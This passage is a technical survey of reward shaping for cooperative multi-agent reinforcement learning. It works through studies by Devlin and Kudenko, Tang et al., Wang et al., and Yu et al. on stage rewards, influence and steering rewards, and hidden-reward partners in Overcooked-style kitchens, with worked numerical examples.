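The flat rewards changed the game. Excluding the 5 points that every path earns, a mismatch now earns 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 points, a match earns 20 and the safe route earns 9. The misleading potential could not change the game, because the agents lose the 15 points it gives them at the end of the episode. But it led them to mismatch early in training, which probably taught the first agent to avoid the letter-picking state altogether. It also made them settle faster, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping.

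The helpful potential is better for two agents that train together, but the misleading one is better when an agent is paired with a stranger. If *p* is the chance that their letters match, picking letters scores 20*p* − 10 on average, which beats the safe 9 only when *p* is above 95%. The helpful potential treats *a* and *b* alike, so separate training runs should settle on each about equally often. Agents from different runs would then match half the time and average zero. Agents trained with the misleading potential would still score 9, because the second agent's choice has no effect on the safe route. Devlin and Kudenko did not test strangers, but on their payoffs the misleading potential would score 9 points more than the helpful one between strangers, compared with 1 point less between training partners.

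### Plans for one agent and plans for two

A potential designed for a single agent also works well for multiple agents when they interact little. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put two agents on a small grid with two obstacles and a separate goal for each. Each agent's potential rose as it approached its own goal, as it would for an agent alone. As is usual when shaping a single learner, independent Q-learners with this potential started better and converged sooner than those without it, and their final policies were equally good.

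The agents in that grid only had to avoid colliding. *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) is the most direct early test of whether single-agent rewards transfer, because its two agents had a job to divide. They could collect six flags spread across seven connected rooms. Each agent finished the episode when it reached the goal, with or without flags. Once both had arrived, each received 100 points for every flag the pair had collected. Neither could see where the other was or which flags the other had taken.

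The extra reward came from a planner, a program that works out a sequence of high-level steps such as "move to room A" and "take flag A". Devlin and Kudenko turned each plan into a potential:

$$\Phi(s) = \omega \times \text{(number of the current step in the plan)}$$

ω was set so that the final step of the plan had a potential of 600, the highest reward available. An agent that strayed from its plan kept the potential of the last step it had completed.

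In one condition, the planner made a joint plan in which agent 1 took flags A and B and agent 2 took F, E, C and D. In another, it planned for each agent as if that agent were alone, so both plans included all six flags. Agent 1's plan began with C, E and F, and agent 2's began with F, E and C. Both agents headed for E as their second flag, and the one that arrived too late could not complete that step and received no further shaping rewards.

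Over 30 repeats, the agents with joint plans consistently learned to collect all six flags between them. With individual plans, agent 1 usually learned to walk straight to the goal while agent 2 collected every flag. This pair still earned the full 600 points, but took longer to do so, and the discount factor of 0.99 therefore reduced the value of the points. As an illustration with invented figures, if sharing the work took 30 steps and doing it alone took 60, the 600 points would be worth 444 and 328 respectively at the start of the episode.

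Both kinds of plan beat no shaping, so the single-agent reward did transfer, in that it improved the team's performance. But it also left one of the two agents with nothing to do. When agent 1 did help, it took flag D, or D and A, which came last in its partner's plan, and it never began with the first steps of its own plan.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several fixes. When they rewarded each agent only for its own flags, agent 1 started working again, but the pair no longer collected all the flags. Each agent followed its plan for two or three flags and then left because it could not rely on finding the next one. Agents with joint plans did the same.

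Devlin and Kudenko also tried making the agents explore more by starting every Q-value at 600. When an action earned less than that, its Q-value fell, so the agents moved on to actions they had not yet tried. Some pairs with individual plans now found the efficient division of labour, but pairs with joint plans still did better by a statistically significant margin. The method scaled badly, and with 12 flags it took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

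Reducing the overlap between the plans also worked. The pair learned faster when each agent planned for four flags, with only two in both plans, than when both planned for all six. However, someone has to know both plans to remove the overlap.

Adding a third agent to the 12-flag version made the individual plans work surprisingly well. The third agent started in the middle, near the flags that the first two had competed for, and each agent soon had some flags that were clearly its own. The number of partners evidently matters less than the number of flags that more than one agent has reason to pursue.

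The joint plan is the better reward here, but its advantage depends on both agents receiving it. When the AI is trained on agent 1's half of the plan, the designer has no way to give the other half to a human partner. If that person starts with flag A, the AI arrives in an empty room, which rarely happened in training. An AI trained on individual plans has learned to do either everything or nothing, depending on which agent it was, and neither is very helpful to a person who expects to share the work.

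### Advice to spread out

Rewards designed for teams can also fail to work as intended. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) studied a simulated robot football exercise in which a team of keepers passes a ball around a small pitch and a smaller team of takers tries to win it. They trained the takers with three extra rewards. The first encouraged the takers to spread out, the second gave them roles, with one tackling and the rest marking opponents, and the third combined the two.

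According to Devlin's thesis, the role reward gave the tackler 5 points for switching from marking to tackling and took away 5 for switching back. The marker's reward was the reverse. Either player could still ignore its role when the situation called for it.

None of the extra rewards made a significant difference when two takers played three keepers on a 20 × 20 metre pitch. The takers without shaping already won the ball in an average of 4.8 seconds, so there was little left to improve. At 40 × 40 metres, all three groups of shaped takers did better at first, but the unshaped takers had caught up after two hours of training and were significantly better after eight. At 50 × 50 metres, the shaped takers had a large early lead, and the unshaped takers needed about eight hours to catch up.

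A single Q-learner that kept exploring would have recovered from a poor potential. But shaping that encouraged the takers to spread out, a sound football tactic, led them to a worse way of playing together on one pitch size, 40 × 40. With three takers against four keepers on the same pitch, the same shaping led to a significantly better result than no shaping.

The role reward scaled less well because Devlin had designed it for two takers, where one tackles and the other marks. With three takers, the two markers also have to agree on which keeper each of them marks, and the reward didn't help them do this. A stage reward that assigns the AI a role in a human team could have the same problem when the team is larger or smaller than the designer planned for.

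The keepers benefited as well. Three learning keepers given a potential for spreading out kept the ball longer against two takers with a fixed, hand-written strategy. The gain was clearly statistically significant when the program described the pitch to the players in one way, but not when it used another description (p = 0.07).

### A different reward near the partner

If single-agent rewards cause trouble only when agents meet, a designer could limit them to the times when the agents are apart. De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues tested this in *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems* (2016), using two agents that had to reach the same goal square, agent 1 first. Arriving in the wrong order at least halved the reward, and every collision subtracted 10 points.

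Each agent normally based its decisions only on its own position. For each position, it also recorded the reward it later collected and where the other agent was at the time. When a statistical test showed that the other agent's location affected this reward, the agent began to take that location into account in that position. This also triggered a change in the reward. Away from its partner, each agent had an ordinary single-agent potential that rose towards the goal. Where the two affected each other, agent 1 kept that potential, while agent 2 received an incentive not to move closer to agent 1.

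In the larger of two grids, called TunnelToGoal, De Hauwere and colleagues averaged these results over 20 runs:

| TunnelToGoal | No shaping | Single-agent potential throughout | Potential that changes near the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per episode | 217.8 | 255.6 | 276.7 |
| Steps to finish | 30.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| Collisions per episode | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The single-agent potential produced the fastest team, but the team trained with the changing potential earned the most reward. It took 3.6 more steps, presumably to let agent 1 through. A designer who judged the agents by speed alone would have chosen the wrong potential, even though both agents were doing what the single-agent potential encouraged. The order was the same in the smaller grid, but the difference in reward was slight (14.25 compared with 14.05).

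When De Hauwere and colleagues removed the potential that led towards the goal and kept only the coordination rewards, agent 2 learned to move as far as possible from agent 1, and the agents never reached the goal. The rewards were meant to solve a coordination problem that the agents had not yet encountered.

A simulation of air traffic control gave similar results. Three aircraft had to leave a sector in a set order, and they learned the order much faster with shaping. They also needed to check on each other only twice per episode in total, compared with six times without shaping.

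Changing the reward near a partner could help teams that include humans, since an AI could focus on collecting onions until somebody needs the pot. But in all of these tests, the designer knew who should go first and wrote this into the reward. Two people who meet in a doorway don't know who should go first. If the AI has learned to hold back and the person also waits, the reward causes the deadlock it was supposed to prevent.

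### Training on altered payoffs

In the cooking example, a bonus steered the AI away from the better equilibrium, but an altered reward can also lead learners to an equilibrium they would otherwise miss. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang et al., 2021) studied this in the stag hunt, a game where two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

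In their version, both hunters earn 4 if they go for the stag and 1 if they both go for hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter receives a penalty *c*, which ranged from −5 to −100. Hunting the stag together is the best outcome and an equilibrium, but it is risky. If the partner goes for the stag with probability *q*, joining in is worthwhile only when

$$4q + c(1-q) > 3q + (1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{1-c}{2-c}$$

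For *c* = −5 the threshold is 6/7, or about 86%, and for *c* = −100 it is 99%.

Policy gradient methods, which include most of the algorithms that train cooking agents, adjust each agent's probabilities in whatever direction currently increases its expected reward. An agent therefore becomes more likely to hunt the stag only while its partner's probability of doing so is above the 86% threshold. If both agents start with random probabilities, both will be below the threshold in 73% of runs, and those runs are certain to end with both hunting hares. With the larger penalty, 98% of runs are certain to end this way.

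Reward randomisation avoids this by training several pairs of agents, each on different randomly drawn payoffs. It then tests every pair under the original payoffs and keeps the best. Under some of the random payoffs, hunting the stag carries little risk, so the agents easily learn to do it. Tang and colleagues proved that *N* random draws find the cooperative outcome with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is 92% for five draws and 99.4% for ten. The agents can then continue training on the original payoffs. They keep hunting the stag because, when their partner also hunts it, the stag is worth 4 and a hare only 3.

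The method also worked in games that unfold over many steps. In a grid world called Monster-Hunt, two agents earn 5 points each for catching a monster together and 2 for an apple, and an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. Agents learned to hunt the monster together when trained with randomisation, but learned a less rewarding strategy under ordinary training.

The same reasoning applies to the two cooks. If both learners receive a temporary 3 points for passing, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/12, so many more training runs will end with both cooks passing, and they will continue after the bonus is removed. The same stage reward lowered the score with a partner who seldom passed, but it works well here because the partner receives it too.

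An agent that learned to hunt the stag this way has learned to rely on a partner who always joins in. With *c* = −5 and a person who joins in 80% of the time, the AI earns an average of 2.2 points from hunting the stag and 2.6 from hunting hares. With *c* = −100, it loses an average of almost 17 points a round by hunting the stag. Tang and colleagues then trained an agent that adapts to different partners and tested it with partners it had not met in training, but those partners were also learned policies.

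### Partners that learn alongside the agent

In all of these experiments the teammates were programs, and in almost all of them the teammates learned together. When the flag collectors' individual plans clashed, one of them had hundreds of episodes to discover that it could leave the work to the other. The first agent in the coordination game had thousands to learn that the safe route was better. A person who meets the AI for the first time has not adjusted to it in this way and is unlikely to play 10,000 rounds to do so.

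The experimenters also usually gave the extra reward to the whole team. But in a 2008 experiment by Babes, de Cote and Littman, which Devlin and Kudenko cite, only one agent received it, and that agent led its partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward. This is closer to the human case, though the partner was still a learning program that adjusted to the other agent throughout training.

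Small games can prove that a particular reward can change what a team does, and they can give the exact threshold at which this happens, but finding out which side of the threshold people are on requires observing them. For example, a 3-point bonus for working alone lowers the team's score by 1.4 points a round if people pass 45% of the time, but has no effect on the score if they pass 90% of the time.

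## Simulated teams trained with and without stage rewards

A full kitchen has far too many states for a designer to calculate exactly when a stage reward starts to mislead an agent. Researchers instead train whole teams with and without the reward and compare how much soup they make. In these comparisons, stage rewards often determine whether a team learns to cook at all. The results are weaker evidence of how well the trained agent suits a person, partly because the simulated partners usually learned from rewards for kitchen events too.

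### What each stage is worth

*Beyond Partner Diversity* lists all its rewards for Overcooked. Placing an onion in a pot earns 3 points, lifting a cooked soup into a dish earns 5, picking up a dish earns nothing, and delivering the soup earns the usual 20. A soup is therefore worth 3 × 3 + 5 + 20 = 34 points during training, of which 14 (41%) are stage rewards.

Carroll and colleagues rewarded a cook for picking up a dish only if a soup was cooking, so an agent could not earn points with dishes while the pots were empty. With two cooks, the designer also has to decide whether the reward should depend on what the partner is holding. Suppose a dish earns 3 points and one soup is cooking. If the reward does not depend on the partner, both cooks can fetch a dish and earn 3 points each, although the soup needs only one dish and the second cook would be more useful fetching onions.

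If the AI instead earns nothing for picking up a dish when its partner already holds one, it has no incentive to make the wasted trip. But it can then earn the reward only by getting to the dishes first, so it may learn to hurry there and leave the onions to its partner. That habit would get in the way of a person who also likes fetching dishes. Removing the dish reward avoids both problems, but it gives the AI no help with this stage early in training.

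The point values for each stage also matter for reading published scores. In two-player Cramped Room, five of the six training methods in *Beyond Partner Diversity* reached the same best score, 315. Deliveries alone, at 20 points each, can't produce that score, but nine soups at 34 points each and three more onions in the pot would produce it exactly. Other top scores fit the same pattern. For example, 596 matches 17 soups and six onions. The scores therefore seem to include stage rewards. If so, a team that filled its pots but never delivered a soup would still score points.

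### Who receives the reward

In the Burrito kitchen of *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, the agents share the delivery reward but not the stage rewards. A delivery that matches an order earns 20 points, plus 20 per ingredient and a possible tip. The stage rewards cover cooking, assembling, serving, washing dishes and dealing with hazards. In *BCR-DRL* (Hao, Nakisa and colleagues, 2024), both cooks share the stage rewards as well as the task reward, so the AI is also rewarded when its partner adds an onion.

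This choice affects how readily an agent learns to help. Suppose the AI is holding an onion and can either carry it to the pot or leave it on the counter for a partner who will certainly put it in. The onion reaches the pot either way, but passing it saves time and raises the chance of one more soup by *x*. A soup is worth 20 points, and an onion in the pot is worth 3.

| How the rewards are paid | Passing is better for the AI when |
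|---|---|
| Each cook receives all 20 points for a soup, and 3 for its own onions only | 20*x* > 3, so *x* is above 15% |
| The cooks split the 20 points, and each receives 3 for its own onions only | 10*x* > 3, so *x* is above 30% |
| Both cooks receive all 20 points for a soup and 3 for every onion | *x* is above 0 |

Splitting the task reward but not the stage rewards makes each stage twice as valuable relative to a soup, so an agent trained this way needs a much stronger incentive to pass the onion. Sharing both rewards removes this conflict but brings back the free-rider problem. None of these studies trained the same team under both arrangements, so the size of the effect in a real kitchen is unknown.

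### Taking the stage rewards away

Wang and colleagues directly tested what stage rewards contribute. Their own agent, CooT, adapts to a partner using their recent games together. They compared it with agents trained by two established methods. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) trains a set of partners with a bonus for behaving differently from one another, then trains one agent to play with all of them. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) also trains one agent to play with a set of partners, but gives each partner a different hidden reward. Wang and colleagues trained agents with each method twice, first in the usual way with stage rewards and then on the task reward alone.

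The table gives the average score per game and, after the ±, the standard deviation across training runs. Wang and colleagues trained each method three times.

| Kitchen | MEP with stage rewards | MEP without | HSP with stage rewards | HSP without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 4.6 ± 1.4 | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 10.2 ± 10.1 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 16.6 ± 1.2 | 5.6 ± 10.6 | 29.4 ± 3.8 | −1.9 ± 1.7 |
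| Counter Circuit | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 21.4 ± 1.7 | 8.3 ± 4.6 |
| Bothway Coordination | 22.8 ± 5.6 | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 41.8 ± 37.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 127.4 ± 5.7 | 133.5 ± 3.8 | 134.0 ± 2.2 | 130.9 ± 5.2 |

Each game lasted 200 time steps, half the usual length. In Coordination Ring, MEP and HSP agents trained with stage rewards both delivered about two soups per game. Without stage rewards, MEP agents delivered about one soup every four games and HSP agents about one every two. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents delivered six or seven soups per game with or without stage rewards.

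The stage rewards made the most difference to MEP in Coordination Ring, where a partner can easily get in the way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks have separate areas and can work independently, so a beginner can make its first delivery by chance whatever its partner is doing. The length of the task can't fully explain the difference, since a soup goes through the same stages in both kitchens, but the distances between onions, pots and dishes may also have played a part.

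Stage rewards are not always enough. In Counter Circuit, MEP delivered only about one soup every ten games with or without them, while HSP, which also had stage rewards, delivered about one per game. The training partners probably explain the gap, since the two methods differ mainly in how they create those partners.

Without stage rewards, scores sometimes varied widely between runs of the same method. HSP's average in Bothway Coordination was 41.8, with a standard deviation of 37.0. Two runs near 63 and one near zero would produce those figures. If so, two of the three runs beat HSP's average of 55.0 with stage rewards, and the third learned almost nothing. MEP's result with several recipes fits a similar pattern, with one run near 18 and two just below zero. (A negative score implies a penalty, presumably for serving the wrong soup.) In these kitchens, stage rewards may mainly make success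 more reliable, though three runs are too few to be sure.

Wang and colleagues also divided each agent's score by the score that a best response had achieved with the same partner. In Coordination Ring, MEP and HSP reached 47% and 49% of the best response's score with stage rewards, and 5% and 11% without. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents had no trouble making soup, but they reached only 61% to 66% whether they had stage rewards or not.

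### Partners that learned from events

The results depend heavily on the test partners. Wang and colleagues used 10 partners in most kitchens and 15 in the one with several recipes, and trained each on a hidden reward for kitchen events. For example, one kind of partner earned a reward for staying on the same tile, and another received a large penalty for taking a dish from the dispenser. Agents trained without stage rewards still had to cooperate with partners whose habits came from event rewards.

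These partners were also fully trained and had fixed preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that, unlike people, such partners don't react to the agent's behaviour. People sometimes work around an agent's faults, which would raise the score of an agent trained without stage rewards. But an agent that a fixed partner would work around might confuse a person. The table therefore can't show how large the loss would be with people.

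It is also unclear which part of the training needs the stage rewards. Wang and colleagues removed them "throughout training", which for MEP presumably includes the training of its simulated partners. If those partners never learned to make soup, the final agent had no competent partner to practise with. In that case, the designer might need stage rewards only for the partners, and could train the final agent on the task reward alone. If the partners were competent and the final agent still failed, it needs the stage rewards too. Testing these explanations would require training the partners with stage rewards and the final agent without them, and then the reverse.

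Wang and colleagues emphasise that CooT relies only on the task reward. It scored 38.3 in Coordination Ring, close to MEP and HSP with stage rewards, and 101.9 in Bothway Coordination, much higher than both. But CooT learns by imitating recorded games from 36 agents, each of which had learned a best response to a partner with a hidden reward for events. Event rewards therefore shaped CooT's training examples, even though CooT never received those rewards.

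In Bothway Coordination, the examples seem to have mattered more than CooT's ability to adapt to its partner. A simpler agent that imitated the same kind of play without adapting scored 99.0. In Coordination Ring with several recipes, however, that agent scored only 9.0, compared with 46.0 for CooT, so adaptation seems to have been important there. CooT's results are good evidence that the final agent can do without stage rewards if it has good play to copy, but they are not evidence that a team can discover good play without those rewards.

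Event rewards can also enter a test through written instructions. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, some of the test partners were language models with agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personalities. Their game manual listed 3 points for an onion, 5 for picking up a soup and 20 for a delivery. If an AI had learned to expect a partner who values onions, these partners would match its expectations better than a person who cares only about deliveries would.

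### Stages that need a teammate

The usual stage rewards cover steps involving onions, dishes and soups that a single cook would also have to take. A team may need to take other steps too. In a kitchen called Pipeline, agents have to pass items along before an onion can reach a pot. Three agents can do this well by dividing up the route, and a programmer can easily write a rule that makes them do so. But the agents get their first stage reward only when an onion enters the pot, after the difficult part is over.

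*Beyond Partner Diversity* compared this simple passing rule with two standard algorithms: MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and HAPPO, a variant for teams whose members may differ. In the three-agent Pipeline, MAPPO averaged 105.1 over 12 training runs, 68% less than the passing rule, and HAPPO averaged 121.3, 63% less. Both results imply that the rule scored about 328. The agents apparently had the usual stage rewards throughout, so those rewards failed as well as the task reward. A reward for putting an onion in the pot gives the first agent in the line very little guidance.

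To encourage passing, the researchers added a bonus to MAPPO's reward whenever one agent put an item down and another picked it up soon afterwards. This is the hand-off bonus that left some agents passing items back and forth without making soup. It lowered the average score from 105.1 to 48.0 in Pipeline and from 176.7 to 107.7 in a three-agent version of Asymmetric Advantages. Scores with the bonus also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 47.7 and 80.5 respectively.

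If a hand-off earns 1 point, two agents that pass the same onion back and forth every four steps earn 100 points in a 400-step game, as much as five deliveries. A potential-based reward would close this loophole. The designer could make an onion's potential rise as it nears the pot, so that passing it forward earns a point and passing it back loses one. *Beyond Partner Diversity* did not test this reward, which would work only if the designer knew which way the items should travel.

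### A reward for giving a teammate something to do

Instead of rewarding a particular event, *Beyond Partner Diversity* rewards an agent when its action makes a teammate more likely to do something significant. This is called influence shaping. It works in four steps:

1. A program estimates which available action would change the kitchen most, judging by where the agents and objects are and who is holding what. In practice this will often be the action of interacting with an object.
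2. It checks whether each teammate takes that action within the next four time steps.
3. It trains two predictors of whether this will happen. One uses only the current state of the kitchen, and the other also uses the action that the first agent has just taken.
4. It rewards the first agent for the difference between the two predictions, as long as the difference is positive.

For agent *i* in a team of *n*, the reward is

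$$r_i^{\text{influence}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\left(q_{i\to j}-\omega_j,\,0\right)$$

Here ω is the probability that teammate *j* takes the significant action, predicted from the state alone, and *q* is the same probability predicted from both the state and agent *i*'s action. Suppose agent 2 has a 10% chance of soon picking something up, and this rises to 40% when agent 1 puts an onion on the counter. If agent 3's chance doesn't change, agent 1's influence reward is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15.

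The program multiplies this reward by 5 and adds it to the others. Even after this multiplication, the reward is typically a few thousandths of a point per step, far smaller than in the example. At 0.005 per step, an agent would collect 2 points in a whole game, less than the reward for a single onion. The reward therefore matters most early in training, when the team earns almost nothing else. The program also averages the agents' rewards before updating their policies, so the agent that put down the onion receives the same reward as its teammates.

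With influence shaping, MAPPO's average score in the three-agent Pipeline rose 48%, from 105.1 to 155.5, which was still less than half the passing rule's score. The benefit was largest in kitchens that require passing. In two-player Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, influence shaping changed MAPPO's average by about 1% and slightly reduced HAPPO's. In the three-agent versions of those two kitchens, ordinary self-play did better than either algorithm with influence shaping.

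The length of the window also affected the score. In the three-agent Pipeline, the average score was 31.7% higher with a four-step window than with a one-step window, because a teammate often has to walk somewhere before it can respond. Extending the window to seven steps lowered the score by 32.1%. A teammate will often do something significant within seven steps anyway, so it is harder to tell whether the first agent's action made any difference.

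This sensitivity could be a problem when the partner is a person. In one experiment, Hao and colleagues made a simulated human act only once every 10 time steps, to reflect human reaction times. A partner that slow would usually respond after the four-step window had closed. An agent that learned to influence partners in a real-time game might therefore favour actions that get a quick response from another program and neglect those that help a slower person.

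Influencing a teammate is also different from helping it. An agent earns the reward whether its teammate does something useful or pointless, and loses nothing for getting in the way, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero. The researchers acknowledge that influence need not benefit the task, so they use influence shaping only to create a pool of five teams. They then train the final agent with a different extra reward.

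### Steering towards the better teams

This second reward depends on how closely the current game resembles games played by the better teams in the pool. Each team receives a quality score between 0 and 1, and a program estimates which teams the last 20 steps of play resemble. The average of the quality scores, weighted by these estimates, is the quality *Q* of the current game. At each step, the agent receives

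$$r_t^{\text{steer}} = \max\left(Q_{t+10}-Q_t,\,0\right)$$

multiplied by 0.5. It therefore earns a reward when the game looks more like good teamwork ten steps later.

The formula closely resembles potential-based shaping, with *Q* as the potential, but it ignores falls in quality. This removes the cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe. Suppose *Q* switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every ten steps of a 400-step game. The agent would earn 0.3 points on each of 200 steps, or 60 points, as much as three deliveries. If it also lost points when *Q* fell, it would finish with 3.

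Such rapid switching is unlikely, because the quality estimate covers 20 steps of play. The steering reward is also small, normally about 0.005 points per step. The researchers ignored falls in quality to keep training stable, and they may well have been right. Still, an agent could collect this reward repeatedly without making lasting progress, and the theorem does not rule this out.

Steering also affects what the AI tries to get from its partner. The agent earns a steering reward for moving the game towards habits that worked for one of five simulated teams. If a person has an equally good method that none of those teams used, the agent gets no steering reward for joining in. *Beyond Partner Diversity* lists as a limitation that the pool may lack the kinds of cooperation people prefer. The task reward still favours any method that produces soup, but the agent can learn that a method works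 only if it encounters it in training.

### Extra rewards with an imitated human

Hao and colleagues instead trained their AI with Carroll and colleagues' imitation models of people, keeping a separate set for testing. The AI received the usual stage rewards, which faded over time, and two extra rewards meant to encourage exploration.

The first rewards the AI for choosing actions that its current policy makes unlikely. If π is the probability of the chosen action, the reward is −log π. For example, if the policy gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, choosing them earns 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 respectively. This gives an agent that always goes for onions a reason to try fetching a dish.

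On average, this reward equals entropy, the standard measure of how varied a policy is, although Hao and colleagues present it as an improvement on entropy. In their example, the agent takes three actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80, which is exactly the entropy of the policy. The method may still have a benefit, but it can't come from a new way of valuing rare actions.

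The second extra reward involves the human. The program imagines what the kitchen would look like if the human had made the same move and the AI had done nothing. It then compares the AI's policy in the two situations:

$$r^{\text{human}} = \lambda\left|\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(\tilde a\mid\tilde o)}\right|$$

Here *o* is what the AI actually observes and *a* is the action it takes. The symbols with a tilde are the imagined observation and the action the AI would take in response. If the two actions have probabilities of 60% and 20%, in either order, the logarithm is about 1.1.

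The reward therefore depends on how differently the policy treats the two situations, not on whether the AI's action helps the human. Its weight λ was also only 0.02 in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, while the reward for unlikely actions had a weight of 1.

The reward for unlikely actions can become too large. An agent that chose among its six possible actions at random would earn log 6, or about 1.8 points, per step. Over 400 steps this comes to 717 points, the equivalent of almost 36 soups. Hao and colleagues therefore adjust the weights of the rewards after every round of training. For each kind of reward, they divide the previous round's average by the current round's average and give more weight to rewards with a higher ratio.

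If all three averages stay the same, each reward has a weight of 1. If the combined task and stage reward halves while the other two stay the same, its weight rises to 1.73 and theirs fall to 0.64. A drop in soup production therefore makes training put more weight on making soup. After a fixed number of rounds, the program removes both exploration rewards. Hao and colleagues chose this number separately for each kitchen from the training results, and it ranged from 100 in Cramped Room to 300 in Coordination Ring.

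In Cramped Room, the AI earned about 20% more task reward than an agent trained with stage rewards alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, its performance stabilized after about 130 rounds of training instead of 210. The improvement in Coordination Ring was smaller. Hao and colleagues based these results on five training runs and 2,000 test games per kitchen. When they left out the changing weights, performance in Cramped Room became unstable after 100 rounds, which fits the concern that exploration rewards can outweigh the reward for making soup.

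Hao and colleagues also tested the method in a task where an AI and a simulated human explored a grid together. Each new cell earned 2 points and completing the grid earned 20. The AI again did better with the exploration rewards, although the simulated human moved at random. They interpret this as a sign that the method generalises to different partners. But a partner that moves at random has no intentions to understand, so the improvement probably came from better exploration rather than better coordination.

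Rewarding varied behaviour doesn't reliably improve an agent's score. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* tests an agent that first learned distinct skills from a diversity reward and then learned to use them for cooking. With a human proxy in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, this agent averaged zero points, compared with 80 for an agent trained without a diversity reward. An agent that learned distinct skills and cooking at the same time averaged 124. The weight of its diversity reward fell to a twentieth of its initial value during training.

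Hao and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward for influencing its human partner's actions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent's performance dropped significantly when they replaced the human model used in training with the one reserved for testing. The two agents trained without this reward handled the change much better. Both human models imitated people playing the same game in the same kitchen, so a real person could easily differ more from the training model than the test model did. A reward for influence depends on how a particular partner responds, so an agent can become very good at influencing its training partner without being good at influencing others.

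## Simulated partners trained on different rewards

A simulated partner usually learns from the same task reward as the agent that will practise with it. It may be clumsy or take a different route round the kitchen, but it has still been trained to make as much soup as possible. People sometimes play for other reasons, and two developers who agree on the task reward may still choose different stage rewards. Researchers have therefore trained partners and agents on a range of rewards. This can greatly improve an agent's score with new partners, but much of the improvement may come from the way varied rewards lead the agent into parts of the game it would otherwise never see.

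### A partner who prefers tomatoes

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a kitchen called Distant Tomato to illustrate the problem. The team can make a soup from three onions or three tomatoes, and either soup earns 20 points. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns nothing.

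The first agent was trained with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains several pairs by self-play, saves copies from different points in training so that the pool contains both skilled and unskilled partners, and then trains one agent to play with all of them. Every partner in the pool ended up making only onion soup. The agent learned to fetch onions whatever its partner did, so when a partner started a tomato soup, the agent added an onion and ruined it.

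In HSP, which is Yu and colleagues' own method, each simulated partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of kitchen events:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here φ records whether event *k* happens at this step, and *w* is its weight. In the kitchens that have only onions, a program picks each weight at random from a short list:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
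| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a cooked soup | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The task reward itself | 0, 1 |

These lists allow 216 combinations. In half of them, the task reward has a weight of zero, so the partner gains nothing from a delivery and may lose 10 points. The lists for Distant Tomato allow 34,992 combinations, including some in which the partner earns 10 points for ruining a soup.

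The program draws 36 sets of weights. For each set, it trains two policies together, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other to maximise the task reward, and keeps only the first as a partner. Drawing random weights is similar to reward randomisation, except that these partners keep their altered rewards instead of returning to the original payoffs.

Many of the 36 partners behave alike, because different weights can favour the same behaviour. The program therefore counts how often each partner causes each event in an average game, and looks for a set *S* of 18 partners with a large total difference:

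$$ED(S)=\sum_{i,j\in S}\sum_k c_k\,\big|EC_k^{(i)}-EC_k^{(j)}\big|$$

*EC* is the average count, and *c* is 1 divided by the highest count of that event for any partner. Suppose one partner puts 30 onions in the pot and takes 4 dishes, another puts in no onions and takes 8 dishes, and 30 and 8 are the highest counts for any partner. Their difference is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Without the scaling, it would be 30 + 4 = 34, mostly from the onions. The program starts with a random partner and keeps adding whichever one raises the total most.

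Yu and colleagues add 18 more partners to these 18. They train six partners to make soup, using MEP's bonus for variety, and save each one at the beginning, middle and end of training. The final agent then plays with randomly chosen partners from the combined pool for 100 million time steps. It learns from the task reward and from stage rewards that fade during training. It also has a memory of the game so far, so it can learn to act differently with a partner who has just fetched two tomatoes.

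### What the lemma proves

Yu and colleagues prove a lemma to justify describing people by hidden rewards. For any policy that gives the probability of each action in each state, there is a hidden reward under which the policy forms a Nash equilibrium with a teammate who maximises the task reward.

Taken literally, the lemma is almost trivial, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere is enough. A person who earns nothing whatever happens can't gain by changing policy, so every policy is a best response. The proof is more informative than the statement. It adds a bonus for unpredictability, with weight α, and then constructs a reward that makes the person's policy the best one. One reward of this kind is

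$$R_w(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Suppose α is 1 and, at some point in the game, a person goes for a tomato 80% of the time and an onion 20% of the time. The hidden reward is then −0.22 for the tomato and −1.61 for the onion. With the bonus included, the person's own mixture earns an average of 0, and every other mixture earns less. For example, always choosing the tomato earns −0.22, as does choosing each half the time.

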